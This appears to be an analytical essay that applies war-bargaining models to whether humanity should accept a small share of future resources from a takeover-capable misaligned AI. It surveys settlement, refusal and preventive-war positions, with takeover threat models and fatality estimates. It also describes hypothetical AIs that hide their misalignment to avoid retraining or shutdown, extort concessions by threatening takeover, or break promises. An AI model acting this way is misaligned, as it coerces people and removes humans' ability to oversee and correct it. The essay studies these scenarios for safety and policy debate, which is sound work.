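# Whether humans would accept ceding most future resources to a misaligned AI

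## The choice and the bargaining model behind it

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects. Most research on the long-run risks of AI is about how to avoid building such a system or how to keep control of one. A smaller body of work is about what would happen if those efforts failed and the two sides could still negotiate. War harms even the side that expects to win, so a powerful AI might have reason to offer people a share of future resources in return for not resisting. People would then have to decide whether to accept.

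The choice arises when humanity faces a takeover-capable AI, meaning an AI system, or a coalition of them, that would probably win a conflict with humanity. Governments still command armies, and people still run many of the power stations and data centres that the AI needs, so resistance would do damage and might succeed. The AI proposes a settlement, which is an agreement to divide control of future resources between humans and itself. The AI would get most of the resources, and people would keep a fraction, called the human share. If people reject the offer, the two sides fight.

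This hypothetical case reverses the deals that AI safety researchers have seriously proposed so far. *Making deals with early schemers*, from Redwood Research, an organisation that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, describes an offer that developers might make to an early misaligned system. The system would help make later systems safe and be compensated through a donation to a foundation that furthers its interests. Humans are the stronger party in that deal and give up a modest amount, whereas a takeover-capable AI would be the stronger party and decide how much humans must give up.

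### The resources at stake

Future resources are matter and energy, and almost all of them lie far from Earth. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated how much of the universe a civilisation starting from Earth could ever settle. Cosmic expansion sets a limit, because distant galaxies recede from ours at an accelerating rate and probes can never reach those beyond a certain distance. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far probes leaving now could travel at different speeds, then converted distance into galaxies using the average density of bright galaxies. Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.13 billion galaxies, compared with 762 million at 80% and 116 million at 50%.

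The top figure, about 4 billion galaxies, is the usual estimate of the reachable universe. It is also the most speculative of the three, because a probe arriving at such speed has to brake, and Armstrong and Sandberg's design for that uses antimatter. They also consider probes that coast to the most distant galaxies and let cosmic expansion slow them down. Nuclear fission, the most conservative of their rockets, puts about 36 times fewer galaxies within reach. They do not regard energy as a serious obstacle in any of these cases. With solar collectors built around the Sun from the material of Mercury, the launches would use at most about six hours of the Sun's output if each self-copying machine weighed 30 grams. These counts depend on present-day cosmology, and *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) warns that a change in the physics could alter far-future scenarios dramatically.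 Other civilisations may also claim part of the territory. A bargain over fractions works the same way whichever count is right, although the number of galaxies in a given fraction depends on the count.

One per cent of 4.13 billion galaxies is about 41 million galaxies. If an AI left people only the Milky Way, they would have some 250 billion stars but roughly one part in 4 billion of the total. "A small share" can therefore describe offers that differ by many orders of magnitude, from a single planet to hundreds of millions of galaxies.

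People with a tiny share of future resources could still live well. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats this as a likely outcome of present AI development: humanity survives, perhaps with no restriction on the quality of life that modest resources allow, but never again controls more than a small part of the future. In the long run, a small stock of resources limits how large a civilisation can grow and how long it can continue, because a given amount of matter supports only so much computation, and stars and black holes do not last for ever.

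### Fearon's model

Political scientists have a standard way to analyse a strong party's offer to a weaker one. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that because war is destructive, both sides would have done better to agree on its eventual outcome beforehand, without fighting. Many scholars had explained war by saying that each side expects to gain more than it loses. Fearon replied that this explains why a side might prefer war to the status quo, but not why the two sides cannot find a third arrangement that both prefer to war.

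His model has two parties, A and B, and a prize worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability p and takes the whole prize; otherwise B takes it. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and costs B an amount c_B, both on the same scale as the prize. The expected value of war is then:

- for A, p − c_A
- for B, 1 − p − c_B

These values fix each side's reservation point, the worst settlement it would still prefer to conflict. Suppose a settlement gives A the share x and leaves B with 1 − x. A prefers it to war if x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it to war if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + c_B. Both conditions hold together whenever

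p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, the combined cost of the war, so it exists as long as fighting has any cost. A higher p shifts the range in A's favour but does not change its width.

Fearon illustrates the result with $100. Two people may split the money by agreement, or each may pay $20 to fight for it with an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives each person more than $30 therefore leaves both better off than a fight.

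The argument depends on several conditions. Both sides must agree on the odds. If each person feels certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much. They must also be able to divide the prize, or make up for an awkward division with payments or concessions elsewhere. And they must be able to keep their promises, because even an attractive agreement is no use if they expect each other to break it.

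Fearon also assumes that neither side enjoys gambling. A risk-neutral party values a gamble at its average result, so a 5% chance of everything is worth the same to it as 5% for certain. A risk-averse party prefers the certain 5%, which widens the bargaining range. Fearon thought that few state leaders, with the possible exception of Hitler, had a taste for staking their survival on long odds.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that neither a taste for risk nor an indivisible prize removes the bargaining range by itself. Two parties who want all or nothing can draw lots at the odds war would have given them, which gives them the same chances without the destruction. The problem is that the loser may not honour the result. In Powell's account, the ability to keep promises is therefore the condition that matters most.

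### The model with numbers

Powell also models the losses from war in a way that suits a contest over resources. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the winner takes what remains. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. These values add up to 1 − d, so avoiding war leaves a surplus of d for the parties to share. A's share in a settlement can be anywhere from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

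Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applied this version to conflict between humans and AI systems. (The preprint of Goldstein's paper misprints the upper end of the range as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is B's value for war and not A's largest possible share.)

Take an AI that would win with probability 0.95, in a war that would destroy 10% of the resources.

- War is worth 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 to the AI, so it will accept no less than 85.5%.
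- War is worth 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to humans, so risk-neutral humans will accept no less than 4.5%.
- The human share can therefore lie between 4.5% and 14.5%.

On the estimate of 4.13 billion galaxies, that is a range from about 186 million galaxies to about 599 million.

The 10% makes more sense as a one-in-ten chance that the war ruins both sides' prospects than as the destruction of a tenth of the resources, because a war on one planet could hardly destroy a tenth of 4 billion galaxies. The war might, for instance, wreck the only industrial base from which anyone could leave the solar system. The two readings are equivalent to a risk-neutral party.

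The settlement's place in the range depends on who can make the final offer. In Powell's simplest game, one side makes a single proposal, and it offers the other just enough to make fighting no better than accepting. An AI in that position would offer humans 4.5%, or slightly more, and keep the entire surplus. Humans who could make the final offer would hold out for 14.5%. In the model, then, accepting an offer at the bottom of the range leaves humans almost no better off than fighting, while accepting 10% gives them more than twice the value of fighting.

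The 4.5% figure also counts only resources, which leaves out much that people care about. If they care about the deaths a war would cause, Fearon's separate cost terms can include those deaths, and the human minimum then falls below 4.5%. It also falls for people who value each additional galaxy less than the one before. The AI's minimum of 85.5% is stipulated. A real system might demand more or less, for reasons that are hard to predict, but the human decision begins once the AI has made its demand.

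Disagreement about the odds could fairly easily eliminate the bargaining range. The AI will concede at most 14.5%. Humans who put their chance of winning at one in five would value war at 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, so they would refuse every offer the AI was willing to make. The range disappears once the human estimate exceeds about 16%. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war between humans and AI systems to learn from. He also thinks many people will overrate their chances because they have trouble imagining an AI as an adversary at all.

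### Where the model fits badly

The model implies that if both sides know the odds and can rely on each other's promises, the weaker party should always concede, no matter how much the stronger one demands, because conceding leaves it better off than fighting by the amount the war would have destroyed. Powell contrasts this with Britain's decisions in 1939, when the government became less willing to satisfy Hitler as it grew surer of what he wanted. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east. A model in which better information leads to agreement cannot easily explain this growing resistance. Powell looks for the explanation in commitment problems, where a settlement that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them has no reason to trust the other to keep it later.

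Goldstein also limits his analysis to AI systems that have conflicting goals, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little danger, and much stronger ones have little reason to bargain, because the stronger side's costs of conflict shrink towards zero as the gap in power widens. He compares the position of these stronger systems to that of people who step on ant-hills.

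| AI's chance of winning | Fraction that war destroys | Least that humans accept | Most that the AI concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.9% | 10.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99% | 1.99% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In the second row, an AI that is nearly sure to win will still concede up to 10.9% if the war would be destructive enough. Human bargaining power in this model depends less on the chance of winning than on the ability to make the war destructive, and it disappears once the AI can win with little damage. The case of 95% and 10% assumes an AI that people can still hurt. Such an AI is towards the strong end of the middle range of capabilities that Goldstein has in mind, and if AI passes through that range quickly, the period in which this kind of bargain makes sense will be short.

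Once people have lost their bargaining power, an AI might still leave them something out of regard for them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* bases its forecast on that possibility, arguing that an AI that cared even slightly about human welfare could keep humanity going because doing so would take a trivial part of its resources. People would have no part in setting their share and could not use threats to raise it.

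### Three questions and five positions

A reservation point of 4.5% is the least that a single, risk-neutral decision-maker who cared only about resources would take in preference to war. It doesn't settle what real people would accept, or what they should accept. History, experiments, polls and the conduct of governments provide evidence for predicting what people would accept. What they should accept depends on what a share of the future is worth and how far anyone can rely on the AI's word. The two answers can easily differ, since people may accept terms they should refuse out of fear, or reject acceptable ones out of pride or anger.

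Fearon's model treats each side as a single actor, so it cannot address who may accept a settlement for everyone else. He says that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject, and he sets aside wars that leaders choose because they get the benefits while their citizens suffer the losses. A settlement with an AI could have the same problem if the people who signed it benefited from the terms and everyone else suffered the consequences.

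The answers fall into five broad positions. Some people would take the small share because they value a secure, modest future more than a slim chance of keeping everything. Others would refuse and fight, because they doubt that the AI would keep its word as it grew stronger or because they think that rewarding a threat invites more threats. A third group considers the settlement itself an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential whether or not anyone dies, and thinks that a comfortable life under its terms would not make up for that loss. A fourth group argues that ceding the resources need not be a great loss, since the AI's use of them might also have value. A fifth group objects to any such deal, whatever its terms, because they believe no person, company or government has the authority to give away the future of everyone alive and everyone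 still to come.

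## The case for accepting a small share

People who would accept a small share compare the worst outcome of each choice. Under a settlement that holds, humanity survives and owns something, however little, whereas losing a war could leave people with nothing or kill them all.

This view rests partly on the fact that people would face the choice only once. Someone who makes the same small bet every day can value it at its average payoff because wins and losses even out over time, but they can't even out in a single bet on the survival of the species. Supporters of acceptance think humanity would be in much the same position as a person who reasonably refuses to stake their house and all their savings on slightly favourable odds.

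### An offer of 0.05%

The 2026 essay *Agenda* sets out a research programme on trade between people and partly misaligned AI systems. Its premise is that people and most other agents could find some trade that benefits both. At present, a misaligned system that reveals itself can expect its developers to retrain it or shut it down, so its best option is to hide its misalignment. The essay proposes institutions that would give it a better one, such as secure settings for negotiation and trusts that hold resources on an AI's behalf.

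In the third of the essay's three hypothetical cases, an AI that is 99.9% sure it could take over asks humanity for nearly all of the reachable universe. It would leave people 0.1% in one version of the essay and 0.05% in the other. Both versions favour accepting, because either share is far better than a fight humans would almost certainly lose. Neither treats this as a good outcome, since a humanity that receives such an offer has already failed catastrophically at alignment, the task of giving AI systems the goals that people intend.

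An offer of 0.05% of the estimated 4.13 billion galaxies would give humans about 2 million galaxies. Whether risk-neutral humans should accept depends on what happens in the 0.1% of cases where the AI would not win a war. If humans would win all of those cases and keep everything, war is worth 0.1% of the universe to them, twice the offer, so they should refuse. An offer of 0.1% would leave them indifferent between accepting and fighting.

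The AI that offers 0.05% says it has a 0.1% doubt because it might destroy the world in the process or might have missed something. Humans keep nothing if it destroys the world, so how much they gain from fighting depends on how the 0.1% is split between the two possibilities.

| Chance that humans win | Chance that both sides lose everything | Value of war to humans | Risk-neutral answer to 0.05% |
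|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | Refuse |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | Indifferent |
| 0% | 0.1% | 0% | Accept |

Risk-neutral humans therefore have no reason to accept unless mutual destruction makes up at least half of the AI's chance of failure.

The figure of 0.05% may come from splitting equally what is saved by avoiding war. In the bottom row, war is worth 99.9% to the AI and nothing to humans, so avoiding it saves 0.1% of the total, and humans get half of that. The same version's second case fits this pattern. An AI with a 20% chance of taking over, and a further 10% chance of destroying the world by accident, proposes a split of 75 to 25. If humans get the 75, each side receives what war would be worth to it plus half of the 10% that war would waste. But the numbers are only meant as illustrations, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

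Most people who would accept are probably not risk-neutral about galaxies. Suppose humans would win in all of the remaining 0.1% of cases, the assumption least favourable to accepting. Accepting is still better if 2 million galaxies are worth more than a thousandth as much as 4 billion. Under linear value, where twice the resources are always worth twice as much, 2 million galaxies are worth about one two-thousandth as much, so value has to level off only slightly with scale to change the answer. Someone who thinks that 2 million galaxies would provide half of everything worth having should accept even if humanity had a 40% chance of winning.

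Counting the deaths in a war has a similar effect. The gap between an offer of 0.05% and a war worth 0.1% is about 2 million galaxies, so someone who values resources linearly would accept the offer only if they thought the deaths were at least as bad as losing those galaxies. Many people would think so without hesitation, but those who count all the lives the galaxies could support might not.

Valuing resources linearly also makes the decision very sensitive to the odds, which in this case come from the AI. If the AI's real chance of winning were 99% and humans won otherwise, war would be worth twenty times the offer. An AI trying to concede as little as possible has a reason to overstate its strength. *Agenda* allows for such errors in its second case, where the developers reveal countermeasures the AI had not considered and its chance of winning falls from 20% to about 5%. For someone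 concerned with avoiding extinction, correcting the AI's chance from 99.9% to 99% would change little.

### Why a likely winner might settle

Humans can accept a share only if the AI offers one, and an AI that is almost certain to win a conflict might not. Matthew Barnett has argued at length on internet forums that misaligned systems would rather settle than fight. He co-founded and works at Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI models.

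Barnett extends Fearon's reasoning about the losses from war. Economists often model people, firms and countries as caring nothing for one another, and those models seldom predict that war will be normal. Barnett concludes that conflicting goals alone are not a reason to expect violence. He thinks the same about unequal power, since pensioners and small nations keep property that stronger parties could take.

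Barnett also asks sceptics to imagine genetically engineered people, or human minds running on computers, who become far more capable than everyone else. Most people he has asked expect these groups to trade with ordinary humans rather than overthrow them. The usual reply is that engineered people and emulated minds would share human values, but a misaligned AI would not. Barnett answers that in the standard models, the parties keep the peace because war is wasteful, whether or not they share values. One of his opponents in the forum discussions agreed that war is wasteful but pointed out that social scientists still disagree about why wars happen, and that several small departures from the simplest model predict war.

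In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also doubts that humans would ever face an ultimatum. He thinks it more likely that no single AI will be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. Misaligned AIs would instead seek legal rights, take jobs and buy what they want with their earnings, because a takeover attempt might fail and each additional ally would make exposure more likely. Humans would start with a great deal of capital and could live comfortably on it.

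Barnett argues that AI systems would even have a selfish reason to respect that capital. Newer models will surpass each of them in turn, so each would want a rule that protects the property of those who have fallen behind. A critic objected that an individual AI would do better to steal before the others did. Barnett replied that ordinary law deals with individual theft, while seizing a whole group's property takes a collective decision, and those making it would know that they might be next. This argument seems less convincing for an AI capable of takeover, which could try to prevent anyone from building its successor.

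In an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett distinguished a world in which humans receive less than 1% of world income but live very well from one in which they are poor and oppressed. Both worlds fit a loose definition of disempowerment, but only the second resembles defeat.

Barnett thinks there is a small but credible risk of human extinction, and he does not claim that peace is certain. He told one critic that he put the risk at around 5% if AI transforms the economy this century. He acknowledges that he stands to profit from AI, but says he formed his main views before he could gain much from them.

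Barnett's argument about jobs and legal rights gives this case little support, because an AI content to earn a living under human law would not demand most of the universe. Once an AI has made that demand, his argument depends on how destructive a war would be. Goldstein, whose paper drew partly on an exchange between Barnett and another forum writer, Wei Dai, agrees that the destructiveness of war keeps most conflicts from ending in one, but thinks that mistrust or misjudging the odds of winning could still lead humans and AI to fight.

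Risk aversion could give an AI a further reason to settle. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers strongly risk-averse systems. Such a system would find a rebellion with any significant chance of failure unattractive, and payments of around ten cents a day might be enough to secure its cooperation. A risk-neutral AI with a 0.1% chance of losing everything would concede at most 0.1% of the universe to remove that chance, while a risk-averse one would concede more. Humans who knew the AI was risk-averse could reasonably ask for more than 0.05%, though they might still prefer 0.05% to a war.

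### What a tiny share could buy

Keeping people alive would take far less than any of these shares. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimates how much in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that an AI in control would expand its industry very quickly, first on Earth and then into space. This could kill everyone as a side effect, for instance by boiling the oceans, and protecting people would slow the expansion. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Because the universe would supply resources for billions of years, the delay would reduce what the AI could eventually obtain by well under a billionth.

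An AI could destroy the biosphere and still protect people by housing the survivors in a shelter. Greenblatt expects that preserving Earth would take more resources than this, but probably still less than a billionth of the total. Keeping people only as uploads, which are digital copies of human brains running on computers, would take the fewest resources. It might take about a trillionth of the total, though he counts an upload as a death if the person would not have agreed to it.

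A share of 0.05% is 500,000 times as large as a billionth. People who received it could keep Earth and have almost all of it left for other purposes. Offers far smaller than any in *Agenda* could therefore keep everyone alive, and an argument based only on survival would support accepting those too.

Keeping people alive would also take so few resources that an AI that had already won a war might do it without any agreement, which weakens the claim that losing would leave humans with nothing. Greenblatt considers it about 85% likely that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared a little about them or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation it met later, would give it something in return. Overall, he guesses that about half of the people now alive would die after a takeover, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He describes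 his estimates as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

The estimates cover takeovers in general, including those that meet little resistance. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI is weaker, because it would struggle more to secure power without killing people, and organised resistance could also raise the toll. Even his average figure implies about 4 billion expected deaths. For people who care mainly about those now alive, this is a stronger argument for settling than any comparison of galaxies. A 0.1% chance of victory would save about 4 million lives on average, whereas a settlement that held could save all 4 billion.

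Some readers of the notes think they put too much trust in slight motives. One commenter compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents, and who spends the whole budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1% for apples. An AI that cared slightly about Earth might likewise prefer to spend the resources on one more galaxy, with its hundred billion stars. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up a billionth of the total resources. He added that even people who try to do as much good as possible would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. If the commenter's doubt is sound, an agreement is more valuable, because without one people would be relying on the AI's kindness.

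### Today's resources and the long run

Owning a share of the reachable universe would not meet people's immediate needs, such as food. In *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, the blogger charlesd353 argued that people cannot count on gains from trade alone to let them flourish alongside advanced AI. In a follow-up post on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the blogger accepts that a misaligned AI might negotiate and asks what terms it would offer.

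The AI's alternative to an agreement is to eliminate humans, so they can bargain for no more than it would lose by doing so. This is the upper end of Fearon's bargaining range. The blogger thinks the loss could be small, because spreading pathogens, poisoning water or destroying food supplies would take far fewer resources than supporting billions of people indefinitely. Humans could threaten to destroy things the AI wants, but even using every nuclear weapon on Earth might not do enough damage if the AI were spread across too many sites to switch off.

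Supporting everyone would take a large part of the resources that exist now. Barnett suggests that people might still be well off with a very small fraction, and the blogger responds by testing a share of 0.01%. The blogger calculates that housing today's population at the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take over 5% of the world's land. For 8.2 billion people, the figure is closer to 4% of all land, and exceeds 5% only as a share of habitable land. Either figure is hundreds of times more than 0.01%, which is about 15,000 square kilometres and would hold some 19 million people at that density. People also use nearly all the raw materials the world now produces.

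These figures are consistent with Greenblatt's because they are shares of different totals. Several per cent of today's land and most of today's raw materials are a tiny fraction of what an AI could obtain from billions of galaxies. The blogger argues that early resources matter most to an expanding AI, since each delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Greenblatt accounts for such delays and still estimates the loss at less than a billionth.

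The upper bound is also looser on this longer view. An AI with a 0.1% chance of losing a war risks 0.1% of the entire future by fighting, which is a million times the share needed to preserve Earth on Greenblatt's estimate. A patient, risk-neutral AI would give up the share needed for Earth to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of defeat. The bound would be too low to cover people's survival only if the AI were surer of victory than that or cared mainly about the near future.

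Growth might make a small fraction of the economy valuable fairly soon. Barnett uses growth of 20% to 30% a year as a standard for AI that transforms the economy. At 30%, total output would increase 10,000-fold in about 35 years, and 0.01% of it would then equal today's total output. This would take about 50 years at 20%, and more than 300 years at the present rate of roughly 3%. The growth would have to include food, energy and materials, because a larger software market would not support the population, and the amount of land on Earth would stay fixed.

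In the years before then, a 0.01% share would be too small to keep most of the present population alive. After a decade of 30% annual growth, it would equal about 0.14% of today's output, and after two decades about 1.9%. A settlement that fixed the human share at 0.01% from the first day would therefore kill most people long before the economy had grown enough to support them, even if the AI kept every promise.

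The two sides could agree on a schedule instead of a single percentage. People now alive care most about the next few decades, and a patient AI about the billions of years that follow. Humans could keep Earth and most of its output at first, in exchange for a slightly smaller share of the galaxies. On Greenblatt's figures, preserving Earth would use about two-millionths of a 0.05% share.

An impatient AI would give up more by following such a schedule. So would several AI systems racing one another to expand, if any one of them would lose much of its position by supporting humans. Greenblatt also expects slight motives to fail under these conditions. The AI might then offer to support only part of the population. The blogger concedes that even this could be better than extinction, but does not consider it a reason to hurry AI development. People left out of the offer would have little reason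 to accept it unless they cared more about humanity's survival than their own.

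## The case for refusing and fighting

Some people would refuse a small share because they doubt the AI would keep its word, fear it would demand more later, or think that living at its mercy would be worse than risking death. Any of these reasons would have to be strong to justify fighting, since humanity would probably lose.

### A promise the AI could later break

Suppose humans have a 20% chance of winning a war this year but would have only a 1% chance next year, because the AI keeps improving. The AI promises them 20% of future resources. Next year nothing would hold it to that promise, because leaving people about 1% would be enough to make fighting pointless for them. States face the same problem when one of them is rising. Both sides might prefer a guarantee to a war, but *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from the blog Political Violence at a Glance, points out that both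 know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may therefore start what political scientists call a preventive war, attacking while it still can. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

Powell works out how large the shift in power must be before fighting becomes the better choice. Let Δ be the fall in the declining side's chance of winning, and d, as before, the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If the declining side is patient, it does better to fight now whenever

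Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what it gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is the cost of the war. In the example, humans' chance of winning falls by 19 percentage points. If war destroys 10% of the resources, the gain is 0.19 × 0.9 = 17.1%, which is more than 10%, so humans should fight. Comparing the two years directly gives the same answer. War this year is worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% to humans, while next year the AI would concede at most 10.9% to avoid one.

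Patience matters because the AI could compensate people in advance. In Powell's model, the rising side can hand over at most everything the two sides would otherwise divide in the first period. With the numbers above, that would be enough only for people who value each year at less than about 92% of the year before. People who care mostly about the next few decades would be easier to compensate. Early compensation would do little for people who care about distant galaxies, because those can't be handed over in the first year.

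The result changes at the longer odds used earlier, where humans have a 5% chance of winning and war destroys 10% of the resources. Their chance of winning can fall by only five percentage points, and 0.05 × 0.9 is less than 0.1, so Powell's condition for war is not met. Even an AI that became certain of victory would concede up to 10% to avoid the damage. But this assumes that humans can still do that much damage later. A growing AI would probably become harder to hurt as it built its own power stations. The most it would concede might then fall to 0.2%, as in the earlier case of 99.9% odds and 0.1% damage, which is less than the 4.5% humans could expect from fighting now.

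Goldstein gives several reasons to expect AI systems to gain power quickly. Developers can improve models fairly predictably by adding data and computing power, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up the development of their successors. Research on earlier wars suggests that fast shifts in power are especially dangerous, because a declining state has little time to rearm, find allies or reach an understanding with its rival.

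Goldstein also observes that some terms of a settlement would shift power. An off-switch would weaken the AI, while a right to improve itself would strengthen it. Even a compromise that allowed only limited self-improvement would shift power somewhat. Dividing the resources creates a similar problem, since an AI with nine-tenths of them could probably build more than humans could with the rest.

The AI might still keep its word, because it values keeping promises or wants other parties to trust it. Humans can discount its offer for the risk that it won't. If a breach would leave them with nothing, a promised share is worth that share multiplied by the chance that the AI delivers it. Humans who could expect 4.5% from war should then ask for at least 4.5% divided by that chance.

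| Chance that the AI keeps the deal | Least that risk-neutral humans accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 6% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 31% | 14.5% |
| 30% | 15% |

The AI in this example would concede at most 14.5%, so the bargaining range disappears once trust falls below about 31%.

The calculation simplifies by holding the AI's minimum fixed at 85.5%. An AI that meant to break the deal would lose nothing by promising humans 15%, or even 50%, so humans can't offset distrust just by demanding a larger share. An unexpectedly generous offer might even be a reason to trust the AI less. An honest AI would also be unsure whether humans would keep the deal, and might demand more than 85.5% to make up for that risk.

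Assuming that a breach leaves humans with nothing may also be too pessimistic. If they could still fight afterwards with a 1% chance of winning, that option would be worth 0.9% to them. At 30% trust, they would then need an offer of about 12.9%, and a deal would be possible again.

Distrust of the AI matters much less to the decision when humans have almost no chance of winning. On Greenblatt's figures, fighting an AI that has a 99.9% chance of winning would save about 4 million lives on average. A settlement that the AI had only a 30% chance of keeping would save about 1.2 billion on average, provided that no more people died if the AI broke it than if humans fought and lost.

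The argument for preventive war is strongest while humans still have a good chance of winning. But at that point they might have little evidence that the AI was hostile, and they could start a catastrophic war with a system that would have left them alone.

### Paying and further demands

Humans could also refuse as a general policy. If they were known never to yield to threats, an AI that could predict their behaviour would have nothing to gain by threatening them. People who favour this policy weigh the demands it would prevent against the war it might cause. They worry that conceding to one AI would show every later one that being able to take over is enough to get most of the universe. If each settlement left humans a tenth of what they still had, they would have 1% after two settlements and 0.1% after three.

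Humans would face further demands only if they kept building misaligned systems strong enough to make them. A society that did so would probably lose its future whether or not it gave in. The first AI to get a settlement would also own most of the resources and have good reason to help stop any rival.

The same AI might also make further demands. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which territory is a source of military strength, so each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Fearon found that the weaker side still gives up its land piece by piece and never fights, as long as the stronger side's chance of winning rises smoothly with the territory it holds. Each new demand leaves the weaker side exactly as well off yielding as fighting, so it yields again.

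War breaks out in the model when a single concession, such as the surrender of a mountain pass, would cause a sudden jump in the stronger side's chances of winning. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to make fighting certain, or about 11 percentage points when war destroys 10%. For humans, control of chip factories or of an off-switch might matter as much as a mountain pass. On this reasoning, they could give up distant galaxies and still refuse terms that would disarm them.

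A policy of refusing threats also requires a way to recognise one. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight than live with the status quo, which suggests testing whether an AI would prefer war to peace. An AI that could expect 18% of the resources from a war but has 25% in peacetime would lose by fighting, so humans could refuse its demands for more. An AI that could expect 85.5% from war, and has much less in peacetime, has real power behind its demand, and would fight if refused even if it knew that humans would never yield.

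An AI capable of takeover is likely to be in the stronger position, which limits what refusing and fighting could achieve against it. Humans might not be able to tell it apart from an AI that is incapable of takeover, because both could make identical demands.

An AI might even bind itself to carry out a threat that it would otherwise abandon. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni examines how two AI systems might negotiate if they could make credible commitments that humans cannot. Either system can commit beforehand never to accept less than a certain share. If one insists on 50% and the other on 70%, no division satisfies both and the negotiation fails, possibly leading to open conflict. A human policy of never yielding could fail the same way against an AI that had committed first.

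DiGiovanni's systems have more flexible options. They can make commitments that depend on the other side's commitments. A system can also block itself from learning the other's commitments, to show that an early demand will not influence it, although the other system may try the same. Humans would find it hard to make either move convincing, because one government can seldom bind the next, and a government facing billions of deaths would have strong reason to abandon its policy at the last moment.

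Humans could instead refuse low offers only some of the time. In the running example, the AI keeps 95.5% if humans accept 4.5%, and expects 85.5% if they fight. Suppose humans would always accept an offer of 10%, but would accept an offer of 4.5% with a probability below 45%. The AI would then expect less than 90% from the low offer, so it would do better to offer 10% and keep a certain 90%. This policy is less extreme than total refusal, but it still depends on the AI believing it. If the AI made the low offer anyway, humans would have to go to war more than half the time over the 5.5% of resources that separates the two offers.

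### Life at another's mercy

Some people would refuse even if they expected the AI to keep its word and make no further demands. During the Cold War, the philosophers Sidney Hook and Bertrand Russell argued over a similar choice: whether the West should risk nuclear war to avoid Soviet rule. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 84936* (2004) lists a July 1958 debate between them in the American magazine *The New Leader*. Russell's article was titled "Freedom to Survive", and Hook's was "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

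In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell recalled that Hook thought Soviet domination of the world would be worse than human extinction. Russell replied that nobody could know the future, and that if humanity survived, its life might become much better than it had ever been. As an example, he said that Kublai Khan, whom he admired, ruled only about a generation after Genghis Khan, whom he considered appalling.

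Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, made the same case at greater length. He argued that even if communism was as bad as its worst enemies said, later generations might improve it, because people had reformed or ended many dreadful tyrannies before. "While men continue to exist, improvement is possible," he wrote. He also doubted that a nuclear war could preserve liberty for anyone who survived it. The best result he could imagine from such a war was a harsh despotism that rationed every necessity.

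Hook (1962) thought the Cold War was about people's freedom to choose their own way of life and to say no to tyranny. He argued that anyone who accepted surrender to avoid a terrible death would struggle to explain why people should have died fighting Hitler. He also warned that surrender might not save lives, and that the West might end up "both Red and Dead".

Hook also argued against the hope that people could surrender now and resist later. A communist government with a nuclear monopoly could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. The original reasons for surrendering would then apply again, he argued, and the fighters would be told to give themselves up to save everyone else.

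This objection is even stronger when the ruler is an AI. Russell's tyrants died, and their successors sometimes ruled differently. An AI might keep the same goals indefinitely, and it would not need soldiers or workers who could turn against it. The improvement Russell hoped for would then depend on the AI's goals changing, or on people finding a new source of power within their small share of resources.

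Hook's own position gives less support to fighting against long odds. He called it absurd to think the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender, since the balance of terror was already preventing both. He believed Soviet leaders would start a war only if they were convinced they would win easily. He was therefore defending deterrence by a side that could still deter its opponent. An AI capable of takeover might be convinced that it would win easily, and Hook's argument does not settle what people should do in that case.

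The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a more precise account of what people would lose by submitting. In the republican tradition that he revived, freedom means not being dominated. Someone is dominated if another party can interfere in their life at will, even if that party never does. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could become cruel and nobody could stop him. By this standard, people who lived comfortably on the AI's goodwill would be unfree, and a larger share of resources would not change that if the AI could take it back whenever it liked.

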